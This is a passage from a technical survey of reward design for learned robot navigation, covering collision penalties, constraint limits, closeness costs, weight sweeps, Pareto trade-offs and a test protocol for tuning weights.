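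Discounting works in the other direction, because the arrival bonus comes later than the crash. If a crash happens after 100 steps and arrival takes 200, the discount factor of 0.99 that He and colleagues use in training multiplies the bonus by 0.37 relative to the penalty. This raises the indifference point from 9 to 21 per cent. Knox and colleagues leave discounting out because they regard it as an aid to learning rather than part of what the designer wants.

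The test can also compare two bad outcomes. He et al. end the drive with a penalty of only 10 points if the robot leaves the walkable area. If that area ends at the kerb, a robot about to hit a litter bin loses fewer points by swerving into the road. A user who thinks swerving into the road is more dangerous would need to make the penalty for leaving the walkable area larger than the one for a collision.

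To demand a success rate of p, the collision penalty has to be the arrival bonus times p/(1 − p). With a bonus of 2,000 points, this gives

- 18,000 points for 90 per cent
- 198,000 points for 99 per cent
- 1,998,000 points for 99.9 per cent.

The last penalty is almost 10,000 times the one that He and colleagues use. Even a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding a crash on each trip may not be enough, since a delivery robot that makes 20 trips a day would crash about every 50 days. Only the ratio of the penalty to the bonus matters, so the user could instead keep the penalty of 200 and cut the bonus to 0.2 points. But then the small terms for smooth steering or staying near the planned path could easily outweigh the bonus for arriving.

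A robot trained with a low indifference point can still crash rarely, because it scores higher when it drives safely. In their more cluttered simulated tests, Van Der Meer and colleagues found that three versions of JESSI hit people in 0 to 0.3 per cent of drives and objects in 1.7 to 2.2 per cent. Under the reward of He and colleagues, raising the success rate from 90 to 99 per cent by avoiding collisions adds an average of 198 points per trip. The indifference point matters most when safe driving isn't possible, for example in a dense crowd or with a dirty camera. A robot with a 20 per cent chance of arriving should then stay where it is, but it would score higher by setting out under every row of the table except the one for hitting a person.

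### When a large penalty stops the robot from moving

Penalties of this size can teach a robot not to move, which is the main objection to them. Early in trial-and-error training, a robot might reach its goal on 5 per cent of its trips and crash on the rest. With a bonus of 2,000 and a penalty of 1,998,000, the expected total reward per trip is about −1.9 million, so the robot learns to stay still and never gets the practice it needs to become safe.

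Freitag and colleagues left out the collision penalty for this reason. In their preliminary tests, it mainly hindered exploration and did not improve the final driving. Robots that plan with a fixed model can also get stuck. Van Der Meer and colleagues compared JESSI with a planner that penalises the risk of hitting people. The planner kept more than half a metre away from everyone for 93.5 per cent of the route, the best result of all the methods, but it ran out of time in 18.5 per cent of drives, compared with 2.6 to 4.0 per cent for JESSI. When people's movements were very uncertain, every plan the planner considered had a high collision risk.

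Knox and colleagues reply that the penalty can start small and grow as the robot improves. The formula for the indifference point gives the limit on the penalty at each success rate. With a bonus of 2,000, a robot that succeeds 5 per cent of the time gains from driving only if the penalty is below 105. The limit rises to 2,000 at 50 per cent success and to 18,000 at 90 per cent. The small early penalties are a temporary training aid, and the robot finishes training with the penalty that reflects how much risk people accept.

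Wang, Lian and Zhang (2025), in *Collision-Aware Object-Goal Visual Navigation via Two-Stage Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained robots in two stages to find objects such as a book or a potted plant. The first million practice drives had no collision penalty, and a separate network learned to predict from the camera image whether moving forward would cause a collision. For the next two million, each collision subtracted 0.5 points from the reward, and the robot received the network's prediction as an extra input.

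They then tested four versions on a real robot in three cluttered rooms, with 15 trials each. A trial counted as a success only if the robot found the object without touching anything.

| Training | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| No collision penalty | 60.0% | 0 of 15 |
| Collision penalty from the start | 61.2% | 1 of 15 |
| Two stages | 63.3% | 4 of 15 |
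| Two stages and collision prediction | 65.3% | 12 of 15 |

The simulation results come from a different navigation model, so the two columns are not directly comparable. In simulation, the penalty was 0.1 when it applied from the start and 0.5 in the two-stage versions, so the gain from 61.2 to 63.3 per cent may not be due to staging alone.

On the real robot, the difference between 1 and 4 successes in 15 trials could easily be chance. The jump to 12 is too large to be chance, but it required the collision prediction, and in these trials a laser scanner supplied the collision signal instead of the camera. Much of the improvement may therefore come from better information about obstacles. Wang and colleagues also report that the robot with the penalty alone swung back and forth near obstacles rather than simply refusing to move.

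Freitag and colleagues studied staging more systematically, though not for collisions. They first rewarded their robot for reaching the goal and making progress along a planned path. Once the progress reward had levelled off, they gradually added terms for driving at the right speed, accelerating gently and staying near the path. Averaged over two learning algorithms and three weights for the added terms, the success rate was 65.8 per cent, compared with 52.4 per cent when all the terms applied from the start. In tests on other simulated robots, the exact timing of the switch mattered little as long as the first stage was long enough to learn the task. This supports the idea that a robot should learn to reach its goal before it learns how to drive there in a particular way. But the result may not carry over to collision penalties, because speed and smoothness terms never penalise an attempt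 at driving as heavily as a collision penalty of 2 million would.

Another response is to start with a policy that can already drive. He and colleagues first train their model to imitate recorded drives. Van Der Meer and colleagues train JESSI to imitate an existing planner for about ten minutes, then use reinforcement learning for seven hours. A robot trained this way succeeds often enough at the start that it can be trained with a larger penalty. But both groups kept penalties smaller than the arrival bonus, so their studies don't show whether a good starting policy would keep a robot moving under a penalty large enough to require 99.9 per cent success.

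### Setting a limit instead of a penalty

The user can also state the acceptable number of collisions directly. The robot then has to maximise its expected reward while keeping its expected number of collisions at or below a limit d. A common way to train it uses a multiplier, λ, and the score

reward − λ × (collisions − d).

The multiplier λ acts as a collision weight. After each round of training, it rises if the robot had more than d collisions on average and falls if it had fewer, but never below zero. If the user doubles the arrival bonus, a fixed collision penalty becomes half as strong relative to the bonus, whereas λ rises until the robot meets the limit again.

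An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two policies, one with a reward of 90 and a cost of 12, the other with a reward of 70 and a cost of 5. The cost limit, d, is 8. Ordinary reinforcement learning would choose the first policy, although only the second meets the limit. The table shows what happens if λ starts at 0 and changes by half the difference between the cost and the limit. The scores leave out λ × d, which is the same for both policies.

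| Round | λ | Score of the policy with cost 12 | Score of the policy with cost 5 | Cost of the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90 | 70 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 66 | 60 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 42 | 50 | 5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 60 | 57.5 | 12 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 36 | 47.5 | 5 |

The robot breaks the limit in three of the five rounds. With only two policies to choose from, it would keep switching between them. In the long run, it would use the riskier one about three sevenths of the time, which gives an average cost of 8. A real robot can settle on one of the many policies in between. It can still exceed the limit during training, which is harmless in a simulator but may not be on a street.

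In the example, a robot can also meet the limit on the average by driving carefully in most places and recklessly in a few. It has no incentive to be safer than the limit requires, because λ falls to zero if the average stays below the limit. With a fixed penalty, however, every collision avoided improves the score.

Setting the limit to zero doesn't solve this, because the number of collisions can't fall below zero. λ therefore never falls, and it rises whenever there is a collision. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore caps λ when it applies the method to groups of robots that must not come too close to each other. Once λ reaches the cap, it is an ordinary fixed penalty, and the user still has to choose its size.

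Freitag and colleagues argue that smoothness and energy use have no natural threshold, so a continuous trade-off suits them better than a limit. A user could set a limit for collisions and keep ordinary weights for bumps and detours.

Whether a limit works also depends on the learning algorithm. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) trains a robot with constraints in place of a reward function. One common algorithm with a multiplier failed to learn with one of the two mathematical forms of constraint tested, while another algorithm learned with both. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), on robots learning to walk, treats weights that adapt during training as an alternative to weights tuned beforehand. Neither paper tests navigation.

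Van Der Meer and colleagues also tested a stricter kind of limit on mobile robots, which applies to every command rather than to the average. Before the robot acts, a simple algorithm uses the latest laser scan to remove commands that would drive it into an object. A policy without this algorithm hit objects in 12.6 per cent of drives, and a similar policy with it did so in 1.5 per cent. Timeouts rose from 0.9 to 5.4 per cent of drives, but the success rate improved from 86.3 to 92.9 per cent. The two policies also generate their commands differently, so the algorithm may not account for all of the improvement. It protects only against stationary obstacles that the scanner detects, and both policies hit people in 0.2 per cent of drives.

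### Penalising closeness to obstacles

A collision penalty is the same whether a robot passes a wall at a distance of 1 millimetre or 1 metre. If detours take longer, the best-scoring route runs right along the wall, where even a small error can cause a crash.

*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* tested whether a larger penalty would create a safety margin. The experiment used a simulated robot arm, not a mobile robot. The arm had to reach around two pillars it couldn't sense, so it had to learn their positions from the reward. It was trained on pillars 30 millimetres in radius, then tested on pillars of up to 55 millimetres.

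Some of the training runs added a cost for closeness. With d as the distance to a pillar's surface in millimetres, the cost at each step was

1.5 × ((80 − d)/80)²

for distances below 80 millimetres, and zero beyond that. It is 0.09 at 60 millimetres, 0.38 at 40 and 1.5 at contact. The other runs had only a collision penalty, at its original size or 25 or 50 times as large.

| Reward | Average closest distance, original pillars | Safe successes, original pillars | Safe successes, widest pillars | Runs with at least 50% safe successes, widest pillars |
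|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original penalty | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% | 1 of 30 |
| 25 times the penalty | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 8.8% | 1 of 10 |
| 50 times the penalty | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 18.0% | 2 of 10 |
| Original penalty and closeness cost | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 89.4% | 30 of 30 |

Raising the penalty gave a reliable margin in only 1 or 2 of 10 runs, while the closeness cost gave one in every run. The larger penalties were 5 and 10 points per step of contact, well above the 1.5 points that the closeness cost adds at contact, so the difference must come from the cost that applies before contact. An even larger penalty might still have worked, since the study tried only these two sizes at full scale.

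The margin made the arm's path about 19 per cent longer. At the end of training, the arm reached its target in 93.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 99.0 per cent without the margin, mostly because it missed targets at the far edge of its range. With the original pillars, the share of safe successes was about the same with or without the margin. A user who tests a robot only in the conditions it trained in may therefore see the longer paths and missed targets but not the margin's benefit.

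A limit on collisions would not necessarily have created a margin either. A policy can meet the limit with narrow pillars and still pass them with almost no room, unless the limit also covers closeness to them. The study did not test this.

The effect should be weaker in a planner like BADGR's, which uses a predicted probability of collision. That probability rises as the robot approaches a wall because the model can't predict exactly where the robot will go, so a larger collision weight does push the robot further away. In town, BADGR's collision label also covers near misses, so its collision term partly penalizes closeness to obstacles.

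Rewards for driving robots often penalise closeness to obstacles or people, but the size of the penalty varies a lot. *RLMM-Flow* (2026), which trains a robot arm on a moving base, applies a quadratic penalty within 5 centimetres of any part of the robot and a large penalty for contact. JESSI loses points when it comes within 20 centimetres of a person. At 10 centimetres it loses 0.05 points per second, so ten seconds at that distance is penalised as much as hitting the person. The sidewalk robot of He and colleagues loses 0.002 points per step at half a metre from the centre of an obstacle. Over a thousand such steps it loses 2 points, a thousandth of the arrival bonus, so this penalty can hardly affect its route.

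Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a collision penalty with a continuous measure of risk, preferably time to collision rather than distance. A distance cost gives the same penalty to any robot half a metre from a wall. That robot is in little danger if it is driving alongside the wall, but it will hit the wall in half a second if it is heading straight for it at 1 metre per second.

A penalty for closeness can also stop a robot from moving. Suppose a robot 50 centimetres wide has to pass through an 80-centimetre door, which leaves 15 centimetres on each side. With a quadratic penalty that starts at 30 centimetres and reaches 1 at contact, each door post adds 0.25 per step. Under the campus reward, the total for both posts equals the penalty for a bumpy step on the lawn, which is more than the reward for progress at 1 metre per second. If the planner doesn't look far enough past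 the door for later progress to outweigh the penalty, the robot stays in the room. The user should therefore measure the narrowest passage on the route before choosing the distance at which the penalty starts.

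## Measuring how behaviour changes with the weights

A user can calculate which of two plans scores higher under a reward function, but not how much changing a weight will alter a whole drive. That has to be measured, because it also depends on the ground the robot has to cross. The BADGR test compared driving with and without the bumpiness term on a single course. The ReViND experiments compared three rewards in several places and measured the benefit of each and how far out of its way the robot went.

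### Grass and sunshine in the ReViND study

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Visual Navigation* used 30 hours of public recordings of a robot driving largely at random around an office park, which were not collected with grass or sunshine in mind. Software labelled moments as sunny from the colours at the bottom of the camera image, and an image classifier trained on a small hand-labelled sample identified grass. The basic reward was −1 for every time step until the robot reached its goal. The grass version changed this to −0.25 for steps on grass, and the sun version made the same change for steps in sunshine.

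At a constant speed, 400 metres on grass therefore incur the same penalty as 100 metres on pavement, so the robot should drive up to four times as far to stay on its preferred surface. The limit is lower for mixed routes. If a share s of a route is on grass, its average penalty per metre relative to pavement is 1 − 0.75 × s, so a route that is half grass can be at most 1.6 times as long as a fully paved one.

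ReViND learned from the recordings by Q-learning, which estimates the total reward to expect after taking a given action in a given situation. The estimate for one step should equal the reward for that step plus the discounted value of the next situation, and training reduces the difference between the two. With stored data, the estimates can be far too high for actions the robot never tried, and a method that always picks the action with the highest estimate will choose them.

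*Implicit* Q-learning, the variant used in ReViND, estimates the value of a situation using only actions in the recordings. It penalises estimates that are too low nine times as heavily as those that are too high, which pulls the value towards that of the better recorded actions. If half the recorded actions in similar situations led to a total reward of −10 and half to −20, the average would be −15, but the method gives −11.

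The resulting policy couldn't reach goals more than about 20 metres away, so ReViND added a graph of places recorded beforehand while a person drove the robot through each test area. The system stored a camera image and GPS position every 10 to 30 metres. It linked two places if the robot had passed them in quick succession or if the learned values predicted a short drive between them. A GPS check removed links between distant places that looked alike, such as two white walls. Each link's score was the learned value with its sign reversed, so a link across a lawn had a low score under the grass reward. A standard search found the route with the lowest total score, and the policy drove the robot to the first place on it.

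ReViND reached 8 of 10 goals on drives of more than 50 metres with the grass reward, while the same learned policy without the graph reached 1 of 10. An earlier system that had a graph and ignored the reward reached 7 of 10, but only about a tenth of its driving was on grass.

The study measured the directness of the routes by success weighted by path length (SPL). Each drive scores

S × l / max(p, l),

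where S is 1 for an arrival and 0 for a failure, l is the length of the shortest route and p is the distance driven. SPL is the average over all drives. Suppose the shortest route is 100 metres and the robot arrives once after 100 metres, arrives once after 125 metres and fails once. The scores are 1, 0.8 and 0, and SPL is 0.6. The table gives the results, with the grass and sun scores scaled so that 1 is the maximum.

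| Reward | SPL | Grass score | Sun score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Distance and grass | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Distance and sun | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.68 |

The grass discount raised the grass score by 0.70 and lowered SPL by 0.03. A sun discount of the same size raised the sun score by 0.07 and lowered SPL by 0.23. The same weight can lower SPL a little or a lot, depending on the map. Lawns probably lay beside many of the direct routes, whereas in one drive mapped in the paper, the sunny route made a large detour through a treeless car park. The sun score also had less room to rise, because the robot's ordinary routes were already mostly sunny.

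The map may not explain all of it. A robot that follows the sun reward perfectly can't do worse by that reward than one that ignores it. Treating 1/SPL as relative path length gives a rough check. The distance-only robot drove 1.15 times the shortest route at a penalty of 0.54 per metre, for a total of 0.62. The sun-seeking robot drove 1.56 times the shortest route at 0.49 per metre, for a total of 0.77, so it seems to have done worse by its own reward. The same calculation for grass gives 1.01 without the discount and 0.42 with it. SPL falls with both detours and failures, so failed drives could account for part of the gap. Poor predictions of sunshine could account for more, since shade moves with the hour and, as the paper notes, the season.

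The table also shows that the grass reward cut the sun score from 0.61 to 0.39, even though the reward has no term for sunshine. This side effect would matter for a solar-powered robot, and a test that recorded only grass and path length would not have shown it.

The effect of such a weight is hard to see on short drives, because they seldom offer a second route worth taking. On drives of less than 50 metres, the sun-seeking robot spent 61 per cent of its time in the sun, about the same as the 63 per cent for the earlier system that ignored the reward. On drives of 150 to 500 metres, it spent 74 per cent of its time in the sun, compared with 63 per cent for the earlier system.

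### Why behaviour changes in jumps

A planner choosing among a few routes keeps the same route over a range of weights, then switches to another. In the invented example below, the planner minimises a route's length minus b for every metre on grass. ReViND's discount corresponds to b = 0.75. The paper also mentions a solar robot that recovers a fifth of its energy in the sun, for which b would be 0.2.

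| Route | Length (m) | On grass (m) | Cost at b = 0.2 | Cost at b = 0.5 | Cost at b = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paved street | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Edge of the lawn | 120 | 80 | 104 | 80 | 60 |
| Across the park | 170 | 160 | 138 | 90 | 50 |

The robot takes the street when the weight b is up to 0.25, the edge of the lawn when b is between 0.25 and 0.625, and the park when b is higher. Doubling b from 0.3 to 0.6 therefore doesn't change the route, but raising it from 0.62 to 0.63 makes the drive 50 metres longer.

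Each switching point is the extra length of the longer route divided by its extra grass. For the first one, that is 20/80 = 0.25. If the reward applies at planning time, the user can calculate these points from predicted routes before the robot moves. Weights near a switching point are best avoided, because a small recognition error can change the route. At b = 0.27, the edge of the lawn scores 1.6 higher than the street, but if the model recognises only 70 of the 80 metres as grass, the street scores higher. The robot may then take different routes on different days for no reason that the user can see.

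A test at two weights can therefore understate or overstate a term's effect. The term seems to have no effect if both weights lie between the same two switching points, and a very large effect if they lie just either side of one. Averaging over many maps also hides the jumps. If twenty maps each switch at a different value of b, the average path length rises gradually even though the path on each map changes abruptly.

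Behaviour is more likely to change smoothly with the weights when the robot can vary something continuously, such as its speed or how firmly it resists a push. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (2025) tested a walking humanoid at 21 settings between following speed commands exactly and yielding to outside forces, and found a smooth trade-off curve.

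### Two weight sweeps from 2026

The effect of changing the weights varies between published sweeps, in which researchers train or run a robot at several weights and compare the results. In *AirNav*, Cai, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained a drone to follow written directions over simulated copies of Cambridge and Birmingham. One reward term was for getting closer to the next intermediate point on the route, and another was for facing the right way there. They set each weight to 0.5, 1 or 2 and trained the drone with all nine combinations. The success rate, with success defined as stopping within about 20 metres of the target, ranged only from 50.4 to 51.8 per cent.

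Removing both terms cut success to 46.0 per cent, so the terms did help. Their weights probably made so little difference because the terms hardly conflict. A drone that gets closer to the next point on its route usually also ends up facing the right way, so favouring one term over the other changes little. The drone had also reached 40.2 per cent success by imitating recorded flights before it received any reward. The sweep measured only success, so it can't show whether some of the nine drones flew longer routes than others.

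*Think before Go* found a much larger effect for robots that search a building for the place shown in a picture. Its wandering penalty applies to every metre travelled and to each return to a 25-centimetre square the robot has already visited. The robot first trained without the penalty, because it might otherwise have learned to stand still. The table shows six of the eight weights in the sweep. The last column is SPL divided by the success rate, which gives the average directness of successful drives.

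| Weight of the penalty | Success | SPL | Directness of successful drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.9% | 72.7% | 0.79 |
| 0.2 | 94.0% | 71.2% | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 90.6% | 71.8% | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 89.4% | 73.3% | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 81.0% | 70.8% | 0.87 |
| 1.0 | 71.8% | 65.9% | 0.92 |

A heavy penalty discourages a robot from going back after a wrong turn, as it must to reach the goal. As the penalty weight rose from 0.2 to 1.0, success fell by 22 points while successful drives became more direct, no doubt partly because the long, difficult ones dropped out. The fall in success hardly shows in SPL, which stays within 3 points from 0.1 to 0.8 because straighter routes offset the missing arrivals. A user who tuned by SPL alone would choose 0.5 and lose almost 5 points of success compared with 0.2.

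The dip from 94.0 to 90.6 per cent between 0.2 and 0.3 is harder to explain. With 4,200 test drives, it is too large to be explained by chance in which drives were tested. But training the same robot twice can give different results, so the peak at 0.2 may be partly due to a lucky training run.

The sweep also used the same 14 buildings as the study's main result, the 94.0 per cent in the table. Picking the best of eight settings on the test buildings makes that figure somewhat too favourable. Two other collections of buildings provide a fairer test. The system reached about 81 and 80 per cent there, 3 to 5 points ahead of the best earlier method, compared with a 1-point lead in the original buildings. So the method also works well in other buildings, although nobody repeated the sweep there to see whether 0.2 was still the best weight.

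Changing some weights has no effect over a wide range because the reward lacks another term. In the robot-arm experiments described earlier, multiplying the collision penalty by 25 did not change the clearance, and *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* reports that a short trial at 5 times the penalty also produced no margin.

### Trade-offs that no weights can reach

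A user can ask which trade-offs are possible instead of asking for the best weight. One behaviour *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The behaviours that no other behaviour dominates form the Pareto front. All three routes in the example are on the front, since each longer route has more grass. A 130-metre route with 70 metres of grass would not be on the front, because the route along the edge of the lawn is shorter and has more grass.

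Minimising a weighted sum can miss parts of the Pareto front. Suppose a new fence lengthens the route along the lawn from 120 to 145 metres, still with 80 metres of grass. The route stays on the front because it is shorter than the park route and grassier than the street. But it no longer has the lowest weighted sum at any value of b. The street has the lowest sum up to b = 0.44, and the park does above that. At b = 0.44, the sum is 100 for both of them and 110 for the lawn route.

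Plotting length against grass shows why. At 80 metres of grass, a straight line from the street to the park passes through a length of 135 metres. The old route was better than the line at 120 metres, but the new fenced route is worse at 145. A weighted sum finds only points on the convex part of the front, where it bulges towards the better side. A user who wants "as much grass as possible in under 150 metres" would choose the fenced route, but no value of b would produce it.

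A limit on length, like the limit on collisions in the previous section, would select it. So would *Tchebycheff scalarization*, which looks at how far each route falls short of the best value on each objective, multiplies these shortfalls by weights, and picks the route whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. The best values here are 100 metres of length and 160 metres of grass. With a weight of 1 on length and 0.5 on grass, the calculation is

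- street: the larger of 0 and 80, so 80
- edge of the lawn: the larger of 45 and 40, so 45
- park: the larger of 70 and 0, so 70.

The Tchebycheff rule is harder to use in training. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, explain that only the objective with the largest shortfall provides a learning signal at any moment, and that the signal jumps when another objective takes over. They trained a ground robot to search for objects while exploring the area and keeping its exposure low, as if in a fragile habitat. Using eight sets of weights, they measured hypervolume, the size of the region of outcomes that a method's results dominate. A plain weighted sum scored 0.199, the plain Tchebycheff rule scored 0.122, and their own method scored 0.291. Their method blends the other two and becomes more like a weighted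 sum whenever the objectives conflict.

Most of the improvement probably came from better training rather than from trade-offs that a weighted sum can't reach, so it is weaker evidence for hollows in the front than it seems. The method also changes how the network combines conflicting learning signals. Without that change, its score fell to 0.187, below the weighted sum. With the change, but with the blend fixed at a setting that otherwise performed much like a weighted sum, it scored 0.290.

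A planner like BADGR's doesn't have the training problem because it only scores finished plans, and a maximum is as easy to compute as a sum. ReViND's graph search would need more work because it finds the route with the lowest total penalty by adding up the penalties of individual links, and the larger of two totals isn't a sum over links.

### Policies that take the weights as an input

ReViND users have to retrain for every new weight. A preference-conditioned policy avoids this by taking the weights as an input alongside the sensor readings. *PCHC* (2026) trains such a policy to control a humanoid robot. During training, it draws random weights that add up to 1, gives them to the policy, and uses them to calculate its reward. The policy learns how to act under many sets of weights, so after training the user can change them while the robot runs. These weights don't affect the rewards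 for the essential task, so the user can't turn those rewards off by accident.

Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, use such a policy indoors. Its adjustable objectives are efficiency, speed, and distance from people and objects, while reaching the goal and avoiding collisions are fixed requirements. (Their system derives the weights from spoken-style requests, a step that belongs with learning from people's judgments.)

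Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, tested the idea more thoroughly on a simulated truck on a three-lane motorway. The truck chooses its speed, its following distance and when to change lanes. All three objectives are in money:

- safety, which is the revenue from a completed trip minus the cost of a collision
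- the driver's pay for each second
- the price of the electricity.

The policy network scores every action separately under each objective, and the weights combine these scores to determine which action is chosen. Training ran for 100 rounds of 10,000 steps. Before each round, the algorithm searched for the weights at which the policy seemed to have the most room to improve. About half of the practice drives used those weights, and the rest used earlier ones to keep the policy from getting worse at them. A fixed rule blocked lane changes into gaps that were too small.

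Pathare and colleagues then ran the finished policy at 500 evenly spaced sets of weights, with five drives each. They did this on an empty road, among 7 other vehicles, and among 13. With traffic, the results formed a fairly continuous front between low energy cost and low driver cost. On the empty road, the middle of the front was missing because slow trucks ran out of time before reaching the target. These trucks all had about the same driver cost, so only those that used the least energy remained on the front.

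For an empty road and a constant speed, the cheapest solution can be calculated directly as 24 metres per second, which costs 3.68 euros for the 3-kilometre trip. The best learned behaviour cost the same per metre, 0.12 cents, in all three traffic conditions. Few navigation studies have an independent answer like this, which is a valuable check on whether a learned front is close to the true one.

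Pathare and colleagues left out every setting that led to a collision, because a truck that crashes early uses little electricity and little of the driver's time, which makes its costs look low. Averaging path length or roughness over all drives is misleading for the same reason. However, five drives are too few to filter out unsafe policies reliably, since a policy that crashes on 10 per cent of its drives has a 59 per cent chance of getting through five without a collision. The energy-saving end of the front also includes trucks that never arrived, so a user should read the costs together with the success rate.

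In *PATH*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) give figures for rough ground. Their system recommends a route and a speed to a person driving an off-road vehicle by remote control. They collected 225 drives from 15 operators on a hillside near Beijing and trained a network to predict five maps of terrain cost and five of speed. The operator's preference determines how the system combines the five predictions for each spot, and is not an input to the network. The cautious setting takes the highest cost and the lowest speed, while the aggressive one takes the average cost and the highest speed. The table shows the recommended routes in test cases from operators whose drives were not used in training.

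| Setting | Smallest distance from obstacles | Average speed | Average terrain cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.18 m | 1.07 m/s | 0.36 |
| Neutral | 0.35 m | 0.68 m/s | 0.22 |
| Cautious | 0.62 m | 0.43 m/s | 0.14 |

At these speeds, travelling 100 metres takes 93 seconds in the aggressive setting and 233 in the cautious one. Users can decide whether 44 centimetres of extra clearance are worth the extra 140 seconds far more easily than they can choose between weights of 0.3 and 0.5.

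The settings also matched real preferences in a test with only one aggressive and one cautious operator. The aggressive recommendations deviated from the aggressive operator's routes by 0.17 metres on average and from the cautious operator's by 0.58 metres. The terrain cost comes from the network's own maps, so it doesn't show that the cautious route was smoother to drive, and the speeds are recommendations rather than measurements.

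A preference-conditioned policy gives its user much of BADGR's flexibility without limiting the robot to a three-second horizon. It still can't respond to an event that was not in its training rewards, and it may behave badly at weights that were rare in training. Its behaviour at one setting is a poor guide to its behaviour at others, so it needs testing across the whole range that users can select.

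### A test protocol

The steps below are for a robot whose reward has goal, collision and roughness terms, and they draw on the strengths and gaps of these studies. Trial and error, the usual method in driving research, includes some of the same steps, but without a plan, researchers rarely record the behaviour produced by the weights they reject.

The trade-offs depend only on the ratios between the weights, so the user can hold the goal weight fixed and vary the other two. A reasonable start is to multiply one weight at a time by ¼, ½, 1, 2 and 4, which gives nine distinct settings. Four more, with both weights halved or doubled in every combination, show whether the two interact. A run with the roughness weight at zero shows what that term contributes. Where neighbouring settings lead to very different driving, the user should test a value between them to find where the behaviour changes.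 The planner's γ and horizon must stay the same throughout.

The test maps should differ in how hard a preference is to satisfy. At least one should have smooth ground right beside the direct route, one should have smooth ground that the robot can reach only by a long detour, and one should have none. The maps should also include a dead end and a narrow door, to test whether the robot still backs out of one and goes through the other when the weights change. Some drives must be long enough to offer a real choice of route. Every weight setting should use the same starts and goals.

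Testing the 13 settings on four tuning maps, with five start-goal pairs per map, takes 260 drives. At five minutes each, that is about 22 hours on a real robot. It therefore makes sense to do the first round in simulation or on stored predictions, and to test on the robot only the settings that look promising or strange.

**Records.** The log should keep each drive separately, because averages hide jumps.

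| Record | How to measure it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals | Share of drives that reach the goal, with timeouts counted separately | A penalty that stops the robot or prevents it from backtracking |
| Collisions | Number per drive and per kilometre, counting real contacts only | A weight that makes risky shortcuts attractive |
| Roughness | Average per metre and the single worst jolt | A smooth average with one damaging bump |
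| Path length | Metres driven divided by the shortest passable route | How large a detour the robot accepts |
| Time | Seconds from start to arrival | Slow driving that path length doesn't show |
| Other events | Anything that matters but is not in the reward, such as flower beds or shade | Side effects |

Roughness, path length and time should be measured only on drives that succeeded at both settings being compared. Otherwise a setting that fails on all the difficult drives will look smooth and quick. SPL is a useful summary but can't replace separate figures for arrivals and path length.

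Twenty drives are enough to notice that the robot has changed its route, but not to measure a low collision rate. If none of the 20 ends in a collision, the true rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 per cent takes about 300 drives without a collision, so the final candidate needs a longer test than the rest.

Before the first drive, the user should set some maps aside and not look at results from them while tuning. Weights that work well on the tuning maps may suit only the positions of the lawns and doors in those maps. When several neighbouring weights do about equally well, one from the middle of that range is safer than the one with the best result, which may have come first by luck and may be close to a point where behaviour changes abruptly. The user then runs the chosen setting once on the held-out maps, together with the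 settings at half and double each weight. If the results are much worse there, the user can add the held-out maps to the tuning set, but will then need new maps to test the next choice of weights.

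## Finding routes that score well but were not intended

A field test may show that a robot circles on the lawn, but not why. To check whether the reward function is the cause, Knox and colleagues propose comparing the total reward for the robot's actual drive with the total for the same drive changed just enough to remove the odd behaviour. If the actual drive has the higher total, the reward function probably has a loophole, meaning that it favours behaviour its designer doesn't want.

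Repeating the comparison with different inputs can narrow down the cause.

| The odd drive scores higher | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Over the next few seconds, but not over the whole drive | The planning horizon is too short |
| Over the whole drive, with correctly measured events | The reward terms or their weights |
| With the recorded labels, but not with a separate measurement | A sensor or labeling rule misses an event |
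| With the model's predictions, but not with the recorded labels | The model predicts the odd drive wrongly |

If the odd drive never scores higher, the reward function already favours the better drive and the robot failed to find it, so changing the weights is the wrong fix.

Most reports of loopholes in navigation rewards, including those from 2025 and 2026, come from training in simulation. Researchers probably notice the worst ones there and change the reward before a real robot drives. Knox and colleagues saw no blatant loopholes in the self-driving papers they surveyed, perhaps because trial-and-error tuning had already removed them. They found a subtle one in a racing game, where a car missed the fastest line partly because its reward favoured the centre of the track. When real robots failed in the BADGR and ReViND studies, the causes were different, such as short horizons and wrong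 predictions.

### Dead ends

Suppose a robot is in a courtyard with walls on three sides, and the goal is far behind the back wall. To get out, the robot has to drive 6 metres back, 3 metres to the side and then forward again. Under the campus reward of 1 point per metre of progress, the first 6 metres score −6 and the sidestep scores about 0. The total returns to 0 only after another 6 metres forward, while a robot that stays at the back wall scores 0 throughout.

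The planner therefore leaves the courtyard only if its horizon is longer than 15 metres, or 15 seconds at 1 metre per second. With a three-second horizon, driving back scores −3 and staying scores 0, so the planner stays. A horizon that just reaches the open ground is also too short, because the route out still scores −6 at that point.

BADGR's goal term would need an even longer horizon, because it measures the direction from the robot's present position to each predicted position. On the way out, every predicted position counts as at least 90 degrees off course until the robot is level with where it started. Moving sideways along the back wall also counts as 90 degrees off course, so the way out gets the lower total penalty only once the horizon reaches about 31 metres.

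Predictions usually get worse as the horizon grows. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Visual Navigation*, the learned values were accurate over short distances but degraded rapidly over longer ones. Without its graph of remembered places, the paper's method, ReViND, tended to fail when it had to drive around an obstacle. The paper attributes these failures to the camera, because one image doesn't show what lies behind the obstacle.

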